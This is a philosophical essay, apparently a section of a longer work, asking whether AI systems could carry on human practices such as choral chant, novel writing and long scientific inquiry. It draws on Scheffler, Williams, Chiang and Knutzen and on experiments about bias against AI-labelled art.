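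The tenor can reasonably ask for a little more than that. If MacIntyre is right that people recognize the goods of a practice only by taking part, the girl can't know what she is turning down until she has tried it. A winter of rehearsals might be enough for her to find out whether she likes it, and after that she should be free to play football instead.

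## Could AI systems be the successors a practice needs?

If all the teenagers in a village choose football over carol singing, the village's carols will eventually have no human singers. By then, an AI system might be able to learn the carols from an old tenor, sing them well, and teach them to later AI systems. Some people would say that the tradition had found successors, while others would say that it had ended and that the AI systems were producing a very good imitation.

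### Who has to survive?

Scheffler takes up a version of this disagreement in a footnote to his lectures. Suppose we knew that human beings were about to disappear and that a new species of nonhuman persons would suddenly appear on earth. He asks whether this would restore our confidence in the value of what we do, and considers three views of what we want to survive:

- Human beings in particular, in which case the new species doesn't help.
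- Persons of any kind, in which case it does.
- People who share our values and try to keep our traditions going. Nonhuman persons with our values might then do just as well, and human beings without them would be no use.

He doesn't fully accept any of these. He thinks most of us hope future generations will share our most important values, but also want human beings to survive even though their values will change in ways we can't foresee and wouldn't always like. Nonhuman persons might provide "some consolation", depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours. He doubts they would seem as good as our own species, partly because he doubts we could have a personalized relation to a future that belonged to them.

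AI systems ought to be stronger candidates in one respect than Scheffler's imaginary species, which appears from nowhere. They learn from vast amounts of human writing and music, so their history is tied to ours from the start. They may also differ from the caregiver robots that he thought could not make people calm about the end of humanity, because he imagines those robots only as nurses and never supposes that they care about anything people leave behind.

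### Artificial successors as insurance

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and expected people to fade away as aged parents do. This didn't much trouble him, and he thought that little need be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about us. Replacement would be less ordinary than his comparison suggests, because other human beings carry on when parents die, and in Moravec's future none would.

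Lavazza and Vilaça want artificial successors only as a fallback. They imagine a slow threat, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses, that would make the earth uninhabitable for people but leave time to prepare. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which the mother of a gravely ill girl wants a robot to learn her daughter's ways closely enough to take her place. A robot would take in a person's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, and infer the person's character from their history, without copying their brain. Other robots would combine average human psychology with selected traits and wouldn't be modeled on any particular person.

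Somebody has to select the traits, and Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that humanity could agree on them in time. They suggest leaving the choice to a machine-learning algorithm that experts would train to find the qualities that best suit a flourishing society, and they expect it to favor rationality and an aversion to harming others. A small tradition could do badly under this arrangement, because an algorithm that selects for what helps a society flourish might leave out a fondness for one village's carols.

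Lavazza and Vilaça think these robots probably wouldn't be conscious as we are, and so would preserve only part of the value of a human world. But they might still behave well toward one another, and might use their intelligence to restart life from chemicals, which could eventually lead to conscious beings again.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the philosopher Alexandre Erler calls this an insurance policy and asks how much it would be worth. He imagines an offer of extra years of life in which you would be like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything you did. You might acquire encyclopedic knowledge, play the piano superbly and finish your novel, but no one, including you, would ever consciously read it. He thinks few people would accept the offer. He also imagines a world of unconscious systems like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, advancing their fields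 with no conscious observer, and he doubts that such a world would have much value.

The AlphaZero world supports Erler's point better than the sleepwalker does. Someone may refuse to become a sleepwalker because she would lose her waking life, and that reason doesn't show that the sleepwalker's novel is worthless. Nobody in the AlphaZero world has lost anything, yet it is still hard to care how good the games are. Erler concludes that we would have much stronger reasons to create artificial successors if we could expect them to be conscious.

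Another commentator, Walter Glannon, asked whether creating AI successors could have any value. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, answer that even unconscious successors could be "active witnesses" to what people had done and could work toward bringing consciousness back. An unconscious witness seems much like an archive. It could be well worth having, as the missionaries' papers were for the Miami, but if no conscious being ever comes along, nobody will learn from it.

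Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, reply to Erler that people can try to prevent extinction and prepare successors at the same time. They concede that a perfect "zombie", an AI system that carried out orders with no consciousness or freedom, would not preserve the value that human beings have. They suggest that hybrids, which would connect lab-grown human brain tissue to digital devices, might come closer. Both sides think consciousness would make a large difference, but they disagree about whether successors that probably lack it are still worth building.

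### Would humanity have ended?

Some of the disagreement about artificial successors is about whether humanity would need any. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct, and sorts opinions about extinction into three positions:

- *Equivalence views*, on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. If everyone freely decided not to have children, there would be nothing bad about the result.
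- *Further-loss views*, on which being extinct is also bad, because it rules out future happiness, art or the completion of long projects.
- *Pro-extinctionist views*, on which being extinct would be better than continuing, although most people who hold them oppose killing anyone to get there.

Torres holds a qualified equivalence view. On a pure version, the absence of people is not itself a loss, so artificial successors would have nothing to make up for. Anyone who hopes that AI systems might rescue something from extinction therefore assumes that there is a further loss. The same applies to smaller endings. If the last carol singers die peacefully of old age and nobody wanted to join them, only someone who thinks the end of the singing is itself a loss has a reason to look for artificial singers.

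Torres points out that Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count even nonbiological descendants as human if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. On such definitions, AI systems could replace every member of our species without causing human extinction. Someone working towards that replacement and someone who fears it could therefore agree that we must avoid human extinction.

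Torres also objects in a footnote that Lavazza and Vilaça's paper explores "digital eugenics". Vilaça replies in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (2026) that he and Lavazza advocate neither extinction nor replacement, and only ask what would be better than doing nothing if extinction were already unavoidable. He is right about what they proposed, but their plan does face the question of who decides which people are worth copying. That question is familiar from the history of eugenics, and Lavazza and Vilaça raise it themselves.

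Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, tests definitions of humanity against imaginary cases. In one, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. Our species survives, but without science, art or complex language, and she suspects that most people would say humanity had ended. So humanity requires more than human bodies. But if it is only a set of abilities, conscious machines with those abilities could continue it after every person had died. She settles on a definition that requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. By that definition, humanity would end if AI systems replaced us, even if they could do everything we do.

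Her definition seems closer than Bostrom's to what most people mean, but we can't determine from either one whether a practice could pass to AI systems. Practices often outlive the group that began them. Chess reached Europe from India by way of Persia and the Arab world, and Europeans could take it up without being considered Indian. Similarly, an AI system might take up a practice without being part of humanity, and calling it part of humanity would not give it the abilities a practice requires, such as singing.

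### A choir of machines

These writers suggest five things that a successor to a practice might need:

1. It values the practice.
2. It has conscious experience.
3. It learned the practice from earlier participants.
4. It changes the practice for reasons that it recognizes.
5. It stands in a relation to the earlier participants that matters to them.

Imagine a convent where nuns have chanted the psalms every day for three hundred years, with melodies and timing found nowhere else. Six nuns are left, the youngest is 71, and nobody has joined for two decades. They agree to train a choir of AI singers that will go on chanting in the chapel after the last of them dies. The nearby town still has plenty of people, and some like to come and listen, but none wants to become a nun.

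To value the chant in Scheffler's sense, the AI singers would need to believe it was valuable, act on that value, and have feelings about it. If they practiced when nobody rewarded them, and objected when the town council proposed cutting the number of psalms to save electricity, they would be behaving like singers who cared. If they would chant advertising slogans just as readily, they would only be producing sound for the nuns, without valuing the chant. Their emotions would be harder to check than their behavior, because a system trained on human writing can describe the shame of a botched psalm whether or not it feels any.

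Engineers gave the AI singers their love of chant much as parents and teachers gave the nuns theirs, and Lavazza and Vilaça remark that human beings don't choose the world they are born into either. Whether the singers could stop loving chant matters more than where that love came from. A novice can lose her vocation and go home, so if she stays for fifty years, that is evidence that she finds something in the chant. If the engineers have made sure that the AI singers will love it no matter what they learn or experience, their loyalty is poor evidence that they find anything in it.

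Suppose the AI singers do all this but feel nothing. The townspeople still enjoy beautiful chant, but nobody in the choir enjoys singing it. It is hard to see how singers without conscious experience could have the internal goods of a practice, one of which, on MacIntyre's account, is a certain kind of life. The nuns would add that chant is prayer, and that a singer who can't mean the words is not praying. Other traditions are less strict. Tibetan Buddhists use prayer wheels that a stream can turn, though they don't regard the wheel itself as a practitioner.

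Nobody knows whether any present AI system is conscious. Scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that AI systems might soon be sentient, according to *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025), a review of three recent books on which beings deserve moral consideration. No accepted test would tell us if that had happened. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed asking a machine about ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies, which a being with no inner life might find hard to grasp. Lavazza and Vilaça think that advanced language models could easily pass unless their developers had restricted what they learned. People have written a lot about ghosts and reincarnation, so a model can learn how they talk about them. The nuns would probably have to decide about the choir without knowing whether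 the AI systems were conscious.

AI singers could meet the requirement to learn from earlier participants more easily than the other requirements. Finneron-Burns cites a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which each human generation starts from scratch, not knowing that the previous one existed. Frick says that the species survives but much of what we mean by humanity is lost. So being human is not enough to make someone a successor. AI singers whose timing the nuns had corrected for ten years would have learned the chant from them, unlike a human choir that found the music in a dumpster and knew nothing about its origin.

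Personal contact may not be essential, since the people who revived the Myaamia language learned it mostly from documents. But they knew whose language it was and wanted to learn it for that reason. A model trained on the nuns' recordings along with millions of pop songs has also learned from the nuns, in a sense, but it hasn't taken up anything it could identify as theirs.

The AI singers would also need to be able to change the chant, because people have always changed it. In the early seventeenth century, editors working for a Roman press cut many of the long runs of notes from the traditional melodies. In the nineteenth, monks at Solesmes in France restored them by comparing medieval manuscripts, and then argued with other scholars for decades about the rhythm. Both groups had reasons for what they did, even if one disagrees with them. AI singers that repeated the nuns' last performance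 forever would be no more than a recording, and if their timing drifted after a software update, the chant would have changed for no reason. But if they altered a phrase because an older manuscript had turned up, and changed it back when the manuscript proved to be a forgery, they would be doing what the monks at Solesmes did.

AI successors' reasons for keeping or changing a practice might not always be ones the nuns would share. When the nuns chant a psalm, they pause in the middle of each verse, which gives them time to breathe. AI singers, which don't breathe, might keep the pause because they valued the silence, or drop it because they no longer had a use for it. After a century of such decisions, the psalms might be unrecognizable. Lavazza and Vilaça accept a general version of this problem when they say that human ideas of right and wrong would not apply to successors who were totally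 different from us. Still, the nuns would be taking a similar risk with human novices, who might also change the music, for example by adding guitars.

The AI singers might never need successors of their own. Lavazza and Vilaça expect their robots to last indefinitely unless they break down, though they also consider giving the robots a fixed lifespan so that they would have to build new ones. A choir of permanent members could keep the convent's chant going, but the chant would no longer be a tradition in Scheffler's sense, because no one would be handing it on.

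The relation between the singers and the nuns depends on the nuns too. One nun may come to think of an AI singer as her best pupil and take comfort in picturing the chapel after her death. Another may feel that she has spent ten years talking to a loudspeaker. Better engineering might not change the second nun's mind, and it isn't obvious that she has misunderstood anything.

As a reason to feel closer to such machines, Lavazza and Vilaça cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT-4 behaved much like a random sample of people on a personality questionnaire and in tests of traits such as trust, fairness and cooperation. But behaving like people doesn't make a machine related to them, just as an impersonator who can answer as your sister would is not a member of your family. Better grounds for feeling related to an AI singer would be that it had learned from the nuns, remembered them by name and cared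 what they would have thought. An AI singer might meet all of these conditions, but it could not be a fellow human being.

### Is it prejudice to want human successors?

Suppose the AI singers meet every other requirement. They are conscious, love the psalms, and learned them from the nuns. If the nuns turned away a young woman with these qualifications because she came from Vietnam, we would call it prejudice. Turning away the AI singers because of what they are made of may be no better, since that seems as irrelevant to the psalms as her birthplace.

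Finneron-Burns quotes Bostrom, who sees no reason to think that the concept of a biological species picks out what we have reason to value, and Toby Ord, who would count any new kinds of moral agent as part of humanity. According to Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Julian Savulescu complains that defenders of a special concern for human beings ignore how arbitrary species membership is and underrate how similar that concern is to racism.

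Finneron-Burns reports that Derek Shiller goes much further, arguing that if artificial beings would live significantly better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for them. Rejecting prejudice isn't enough to support that conclusion. Shiller also needs the premise that people should make way for whoever would live better, which almost nobody accepts about other people. For example, a family with a difficult life has no duty to give up its house to happier neighbors.

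The best-known defense of a special concern for human beings is Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice". Williams argues that "she is a human being" works as a reason in our ethical lives without further support. Racists, by contrast, usually feel that they have to back up their preferences with claims about the people they despise, and those claims are false. Williams doesn't claim that we matter more from the point of view of the universe, because he thinks the universe has no point of view. He imagines wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after fair consideration, that the world would be better without us, and he thinks it would be reasonable to ask any human who agreed with them whose side they were on. Grau defends Williams's conclusions against Savulescu and Peter Singer. Finneron-Burns also draws on Williams, arguing that it may make no difference to the cosmos whether people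 or robots do these things, but it can matter to us because of the kinship we feel with other humans.

But racists also ask whose side people are on. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, objects that Williams has only described a form of group loyalty, and that we still need to know which group loyalties are acceptable. That seems right, and the kinship that Finneron-Burns mentions can't tell us which ones are acceptable by itself, since people have used kinship with all sorts of groups to justify terrible things.

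A preference for human successors becomes prejudice when people use it to deny AI systems' abilities or any moral claims they may have. A grandmother who hopes that her grandchildren will speak Welsh isn't insulting people who speak Portuguese. She would be if she thought that their pain counted for less, or if she refused to admit that they had written any good poems. Likewise, someone who wants human beings to go on chanting can admit that the AI singers are better musicians and that, if they are conscious, it would be wrong to mistreat them.

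It also matters what the AI singers would lose if the nuns rejected them. If the singers want nothing, the nuns do them no harm by holding out for a novice. But if the singers are conscious and long to join, the nuns need a better reason to exclude them than that they are machines, since the choir has room. The nuns could admit them and still think they hadn't found everything they hoped for.

The six nuns may have hoped for different things. One may want somebody to go on praising God in this chapel and meaning it, and conscious AI singers who loved the psalms could give her that. Another may want women to go on living the life she has lived in this house. She can be fond of the singers and grateful to them, and still be right that nobody has come to continue that life.

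## What is the point of human artmaking when AI makes comparable works?

A nun who is asked why she still chants when a machine does it better can answer that she is praying, but a novelist has no such answer ready. If she spends four years on a novel about the closing of a shipyard, and the month she finishes it, an AI system writes one on the same subject that readers like just as well, she may wonder what the four years were for.

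That depends on what she was trying to do. She may have wanted any of four things:

- that a good novel about the shipyard should exist
- that she should write it
- that somebody should read it and understand what she meant
- that people should go on writing novels

If a novelist only wanted her shipyard novel to exist, she had a result project, and an AI system that writes a comparable novel has completed it. If she wanted to write it herself, she has still done so, just as someone who walks up a mountain has still walked up it if there is a railway station at the top. Her wish for readers is in more danger, because people have limited time to read. If AI systems publish a thousand decent shipyard novels a year, people who might have loved hers may never get to it. Whether people go on writing novels depends mostly on whether younger people still want to learn how and have the time.

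Most artists probably want some mixture of these, so we have to apply the substitution test to each one separately. All this assumes that a novel can be equally good whoever wrote it, which some philosophers of art deny.

### Is the making part of the work?

In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius announced the discovery of a masterpiece by Vermeer, a painting of Christ at supper in Emmaus, and a museum in Rotterdam bought it. In 1945 the painter Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it. People then thought much less of the picture, although it looked the same as before.

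The philosopher Alfred Lessing argued in "What Is Wrong with a Forgery?" (1965) that a forgery has nothing wrong with it aesthetically. Van Meegeren had lied, and he had none of Vermeer's originality, but Lessing thought those facts belonged to morals and art history, and that someone who enjoyed the painting before the confession had no reason to enjoy it less afterward. His argument is an example of *aesthetic empiricism*, the view that a work's value as art depends only on what people can perceive in it. An empiricist would judge the two shipyard novels by reading them, without needing to know which was which.

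Denis Dutton made a well-known argument for the other side in "Artistic Crimes" (1979). He imagines two people listening to a recording of some of Liszt's hardest piano studies. One marvels at the pianist's speed until the other tells him that the pianist played slowly and the engineers sped up the tape. The sound hasn't changed, but the first listener was admiring the pianist for something the pianist didn't do. Dutton thought all art is partly performance in this sense. A painting or a novel also shows how somebody solved a problem with limited means, and a forger misrepresents what he achieved.

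Something very like this happened in the early 2000s, when critics praised a long series of recordings credited to Joyce Hatto, an English pianist who was old and seriously ill. In 2007 a listener put her disc of the same Liszt studies into his computer, and the software identified the pianist as László Simon. Hatto's husband eventually admitted that he had passed off other people's recordings as hers. The playing was as good as the critics had said, but they had also admired Hatto for playing that well while ill, which she hadn't done.

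Two later philosophers went further and identified the work with the act of making it. In *An Ontology of Art* (1989), Gregory Currie held that a work is a type of action, in which someone arrives at a certain structure, such as a sequence of words or notes, by a certain path. In principle, two people could produce the same work by reaching the same structure in the same way. David Davies, in *Art as Performance* (2004), held that a work is one particular artist's performance, which we appreciate through the text or canvas.

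Suppose that, by a fluke, the AI system's novel matched the novelist's word for word. An empiricist would have to value them equally. Currie would consider them different works, because the novelist reached those words through memories of her father's job and the system by computing which words were likely. Davies would consider them different simply because only one was the novelist's performance.

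These theories treat a painting as an action, which is awkward because people say that a painting hangs in Rotterdam or needs cleaning, and an action can't do either. Davies is willing to revise how we talk about works if that makes better sense of how we appreciate them. But one can agree with Dutton that people admire achievement in art without accepting that a painting is an action.

Achievement isn't all that matters in a novel, either. Someone who writes a dull novel in prison with a stolen pencil has achieved a great deal, but the novel is still dull. An AI system's novel also reflects achievements, those of the engineers who built the system and the thousands of writers it learned from, but it doesn't reflect one person's achievement in writing that book. This gives readers a reason to choose the novelist's version if they care about that achievement, but not if they just want a good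 story.

### Counting the choices

*Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (Chiang, 2024) also locates art in the making, describing it as the result of many choices. Chiang, who writes science fiction, estimates that a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices, while someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging what other writers have done, which is bland, or by imitating one writer, which is derivative. Chiang thinks the small choices matter as much as the large ones, and that strangers who offer novelists a great idea for a book in return for half the proceeds reveal that they see writing sentences as a nuisance.

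One reply to Chiang is that prompting, selecting and editing are choices too. *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (Wong, 2024), published within a week of his essay, argues that AI art is real, though not revolutionary. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, an early image generator, to arrive at twenty for a gallery exhibition. Chiang would agree that someone with that much control over the result deserves to be called an artist. He doubts that anyone will build tools for such people, because companies are selling a lot of output for little effort. That is a guess about business, though, and Miller made his images with a tool designed for people who would put in less effort.

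Selecting among AI images gives an artist less control than it seems to. Miller kept about one image in 5,000, a choice that settles only about twelve yes-or-no questions, or about as much information as a few words of English. Most of his control must have come from having the program revise the same images repeatedly, so that each choice built on earlier ones. But filling out a tax return can take more decisions than writing a haiku, so making many decisions isn't enough to make good art.

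Chiang also doesn't count the choices that the program makes, although it picks every word, because he thinks it has no intention to communicate. ChatGPT can produce the words "I am happy to see you", he argues, but it isn't happy to see anyone. So his argument depends on intention, and the number of choices matters because it indicates how much of the work somebody meant. If an AI system meant what it wrote, the argument would no longer exclude it. Chiang doesn't rule out that computers will one day do anything a person can.

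His best example is a commercial Google ran during the 2024 Olympics, in which a father uses its AI model to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. Viewers objected strongly, and Google withdrew it. Nobody expects a child's fan letter to be eloquent. It matters to the athlete because the child felt it and wrote it, so a better letter from a machine isn't a substitute. A novelist who wants to tell people what the shipyard meant to her is in the girl's position, even if she also hopes to write well.

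### What do readers and viewers care about?

Researchers can test whether audiences share Chiang's concern by showing people the same work with different labels. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments in which about 27,000 people read short pieces of creative writing. Some were told that a person had written the piece and others that AI had. Readers who believed AI was involved gave ratings that were 6.2 percent lower on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried changing the narrator's perspective, giving the AI a name and a face, and describing it as a tool, but nothing they tried reliably reduced the drop.

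Most of the pieces really were by ChatGPT, so the label may only have drawn attention to their faults. The study's *Online Appendix* reports a check in which 1,572 people each read one of five stories that had won a writing competition between 2018 and 2022. Readers rated a story's appeal 0.393 points lower if they thought AI had written it than if they thought a person had, and 0.390 points lower if they thought a person had written it *with* AI. This suggests that audiences will give artists little credit for prompting and editing.

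Whenever the researchers asked about authenticity, readers found the AI-labeled work less authentic, and this difference statistically accounted for its lower ratings. But readers rated authenticity and appeal in the same sitting, so it is hard to know which judgment came first.

Readers give up nothing when they rate a story low, so *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) also measured how much money and time they would give up to keep reading. Abel and Johnson gave 654 Americans the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the manner of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the others knew it came from ChatGPT. The group that knew rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, which means roughly 61 percent of the other group rated it higher than the typical reader who knew. But the two groups offered almost exactly the same when they could give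 up part of a 50-cent bonus, or type for a few minutes, to read the ending. This was true even among the 37 percent who said they would pay more for human writing.

People halfway through a story may just want to know how it ends, so this is weak evidence of which book they would choose in a shop. It does suggest that a novelist should be careful about relying on readers' stated loyalty.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that the author label made no reliable difference to ratings. Its 254 participants each read one of two stories of about 200 words. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with an AI system's and 4.37 with no author line. The gap between the human and AI labels is about 4 percent, close to what Raj and colleagues found, and the sample was too small to detect a gap that size, so the two studies don't really conflict.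 The label had a huge effect on how long readers guessed the story had taken to write: 148 minutes if they thought a person had written it, and 6 minutes if they thought AI had. In both groups, those who guessed longer times also tended to enjoy the story more.

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) combined the results of earlier experiments. Knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on people's emotional response and liking (27 studies) and a moderate one on how much meaning they found in the work (26 studies). The bias was weaker among younger people, and it varied so much between studies that de Rooij doubts it is a fixed feature of how people see art. In *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026), he said that many of the experiments presented AI as an autonomous artist, whereas artists typically use it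 as a material.

Other researchers compare different works by people and AI, with less consistent results. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025), 102 people asked to choose between works preferred the human ones, but ratings from a separate group of 250 didn't reliably show that preference. *Judging AI-generated paintings* describes another experiment with unlabeled pairs, in which viewers identified the AI paintings more often than chance would predict and preferred them to the human ones.

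Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, combined the two methods. They took 30 of the *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial anecdote in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people chose which of the two versions better fitted the given style. They chose the AI version 55.3 percent of the time without labels, 47.8 percent with correct labels, and 61.5 percent with the labels swapped. The 13.7-point difference between correct and swapped labels is a small effect by the usual standards (Cohen's *h* = 0.28), but it was enough to change which version people chose more often.

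Outside experiments, art often has no reliable label, so people guess whether a human or AI made it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzes an online quiz in which 11,123 people made this judgment about each of 50 pictures. Half of them got 60 percent or less right. Among the 9,152 who also judged their own favorite, people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favorite, and the effect was about as large for pictures made by AI. Of those who disliked AI art the most, 47 percent chose an AI picture as their favorite. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did. Chen and colleagues can't fully separate the two explanations, but under either one, feeling in touch with another mind is poor evidence that one made the picture.

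In earlier studies, psychologists found that people judged the same paintings less beautiful and less profound when they were labeled as AI art. In 2023 Horton, White and Iyengar reported that people found human art more creative when they compared it with AI art. In 2024 Porter and Machery found that readers who didn't know who had written the poems rated AI poems above those of well-known poets and more often took them for human work.

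### What is making worth to the maker?

These experiments tested audiences, so they can't show what making a work meant to the artist. If readers would pay as much for the machine's shipyard novel as for hers, the novelist has learned something about her market, but not whether the four years were worth it to her. How artists live is better evidence of what making art means to them.

Most artists have never made much money. A survey for the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society found that British authors who spent at least half their working time on writing earned a median of £7,000 from it in 2022, down from £12,330 in 2006. AI can't explain that decline, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. The economist David Throsby, who has studied Australian artists for decades, found that when artists can earn more from other work, they tend to use the money to buy time for their art.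 In a 2013 study of German survey data, Steiner and Schneider found that artists were on average more satisfied with their work than other people.

Many artists, then, seem to want to make art and to see money mainly as a way to keep doing it. But these surveys leave out the people who gave up. They also predate AI systems that could do comparable work, so they can't show that artists would be just as satisfied now. A painter who put up with poverty because she thought the world needed her pictures may feel differently once it can have similar ones for free.

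The evidence on commissions is more worrying. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26 percent of illustrators and 36 percent of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. About 800 members replied, and those who had lost work were probably more likely to do so. But Hui, Reshef and Zhou also found losses in records from a large online marketplace for freelancers. After ChatGPT came out, freelancers in the most affected writing occupations got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. The effects were similar after image generators came out, and a strong record of past work didn't protect freelancers. AI systems have improved a lot since, so the losses may now be larger.

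As with the magazine illustrators, pay for routine work supports the art. Drawing cereal boxes may pay for the two days a week an illustrator spends on her own prints, and for the years it took her to get good enough to make them. A teaching job or a public grant could replace the money, but neither gives a 22-year-old hundreds of small drawing jobs to learn from.

Artists have one advantage over the Go champion Lee Sedol, who could no longer be at the frontier of his game. Go players can be ranked by who beats whom, but there is no such contest between novels. If a novelist and an AI system both write about the same shipyard, the AI's book may be better and still leave out what she noticed. This may not comfort her if she hoped to be the first to put something into words, since an AI system might do so before her, as another novelist always might have.

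### Would an AI audience do?

Scheffler listed work for a future audience among the things humanity's end would threaten, but he was less sure about art than about cancer research. He asked whether artistic, musical and literary projects would still seem worth undertaking, and answered, "Perhaps, but the answer is not obvious." He later suggested that even reading *The Catcher in the Rye* might not offer people the same rewards if they knew humanity had no future.

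Some artists seem able to work without an audience. Henry Darger, a hospital janitor in Chicago, spent decades writing and illustrating a fantasy of more than 15,000 pages. His landlord found it shortly before Darger died in 1973. As far as anyone knows, Darger had never tried to find a reader. He may have imagined readers, though, and most novelists want at least one.

In a succession with people, the novelist's difficulty is getting their attention, but without people, any readers would have to be AI systems. These might be excellent readers in some ways, since they could catch every allusion and know more about shipbuilding than any critic. They would also have an easier task than the AI singers in the convent, because they would be recipients, not successors.

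AI systems already judge a good deal of creative writing. When Haverals and Martin gave their pairs of passages to 13 AI models, the models chose the AI version 49.4 percent of the time without labels, 29.8 percent with correct labels and 64.1 percent with swapped labels. The 34.3-point gap between correct and swapped labels was two and a half times the gap for people. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models acquired a bias against machine creativity during training.

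Such an audience would tend to prefer the novelist's book to the machine's as long as her name was on it, and the preference would reverse if someone switched the covers. Human readers show this bias too, to a lesser degree, so it doesn't disqualify AI systems as an audience. But praise that depends this much on the label is weak evidence that anyone has understood the book.

If she wanted her book to move someone, the AI readers would have to be conscious, since readers that feel nothing can't be moved. Conscious AIs would have no experience of fathers, wages or cold mornings, but people enjoy reading about lives very unlike their own.

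She may also have written the book so that the shipyard families would recognize themselves in it. If so, she needs them to read it while they are alive, and no later audience, human or artificial, can replace them.

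## Does it matter who completes a long inquiry?

A physicist who wants to know why the universe contains more matter than antimatter may work on the question for forty years and then leave it to her students. People have kept inquiries going for centuries this way, and until recently only people could finish them. AI systems are now answering questions that generations of mathematicians passed down, and mathematicians disagree about whether this is what those generations wanted.

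### Unfinished business

In 1978 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to explain why he would be sorry if humanity died out soon. He thought "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because it was exciting and some of its long-term endeavors were incomplete, and he mentioned a possible duty to finish "important business". In the end he treated all this as a personal preference. He couldn't object that extinction would prevent billions of good lives, because he denied that the happiness of possible people gives anyone a reason to create them.

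Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, thinks there may be a real reason behind the preference. He suggests that extinction would be bad partly because it would prevent further cultural developments that would make human history more *collectively meaningful*. This is different from people having meaningful lives. Knutzen imagines a time a million years from now when significant cultural change is no longer possible. People still have friends, make art and contemplate the quantum world, but humanity as a whole no longer makes progress. Collective meaning is also different from welfare. Knutzen thinks that if physicists found a unified theory of all the forces, the discovery would be meaningful even if it made nobody happier.

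He sets three conditions on the projects that count:

1. The project has a goal toward which people can make progress. Science aims at a systematic comprehension of nature. Knutzen assumes that art has no such goal, so people can continue it but can't complete it.
2. The goal is worth reaching on independent grounds. Being halfway up a mountain is not in itself a reason to climb the rest.
3. People have already started. Knutzen isn't arguing that the future should contain as many achievements as possible.

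He adds that the reason for history to continue must come from goods such as knowledge and beauty, because justice only requires that people be treated well if they exist. Feeding the hungry may be more urgent than sending another probe into space, but that urgency doesn't show that there should continue to be people.

Whether it matters who completes a long inquiry depends on its purpose. Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. Only one runner crosses the finish line, but the whole team wins, including runners who died long before. If the last runner handed the baton to a motorcyclist, it would arrive sooner, but the judges would disqualify the team. But nobody would object to the motorcycle if the runners were carrying medicine to a sick child, because the purpose would be to deliver the medicine quickly.

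Knutzen seems to value science in both ways. He thinks it would be wonderful to possess a systematic comprehension of nature, and that reaching it would be an awesome achievement. If AI systems worked out the rest of physics and taught it to people, people would possess the comprehension but have a weaker claim to the achievement. They would still have some claim because they built the systems, just as we credit the moon landing to people and not to the rocket. Knutzen asks only for "appropriate participation", and he doesn't discuss AI. He describes scientific progress as "future human beings" carrying the baton, but his point there is that it needn't be any particular people, and he doesn't argue that it must be people at all.

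Knutzen does give a reason to doubt that AI systems could finish the race after everyone had died. He agrees that it would be pointless for people to form a chain of lights that would look beautiful from space if nobody would ever see it and they got nothing out of it. He thinks science is different, partly because people can find meaning in taking part and can care how it turns out. Completing physics on an empty planet would be a lot like forming the chain of lights if the AI systems were unconscious, but less like it if they were conscious and wanted to know the answers.

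Knutzen accepts that once humanity has finished its valuable goal-directed projects, his argument gives no reason to keep humanity going. If AI systems finished them all by 2060, that reason would be gone by then. People could take on new projects, and Knutzen offers his argument as only one of several against extinction, so this doesn't refute him. But someone who relies on unfinished projects to explain why humanity should survive has a reason to be uneasy about finishing them quickly.

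### Does humanity have to take part?

In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny asks what would follow if collective meaning worked like meaning in an individual life. He relies on Susan Wolf's account of individual meaning, which holds that it comes from "actively engaging in projects of worth". On her view, a person has to care about something worthwhile and take part in it, not just admire it from a distance.

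Masny argues that, on this analogy, Knutzen's reasons for humanity to continue would be quite different. They wouldn't expire when science was complete, because Wolf's projects include some that nobody can complete, such as making art. They also wouldn't depend on humanity having already started a project. Wolf describes "the Blob", a person who lives in "hazy passivity", and thinks such a person has a reason to take up a project. A humanity that had never tried to understand anything would have the same reason to start, and so a reason to survive long enough to do it.

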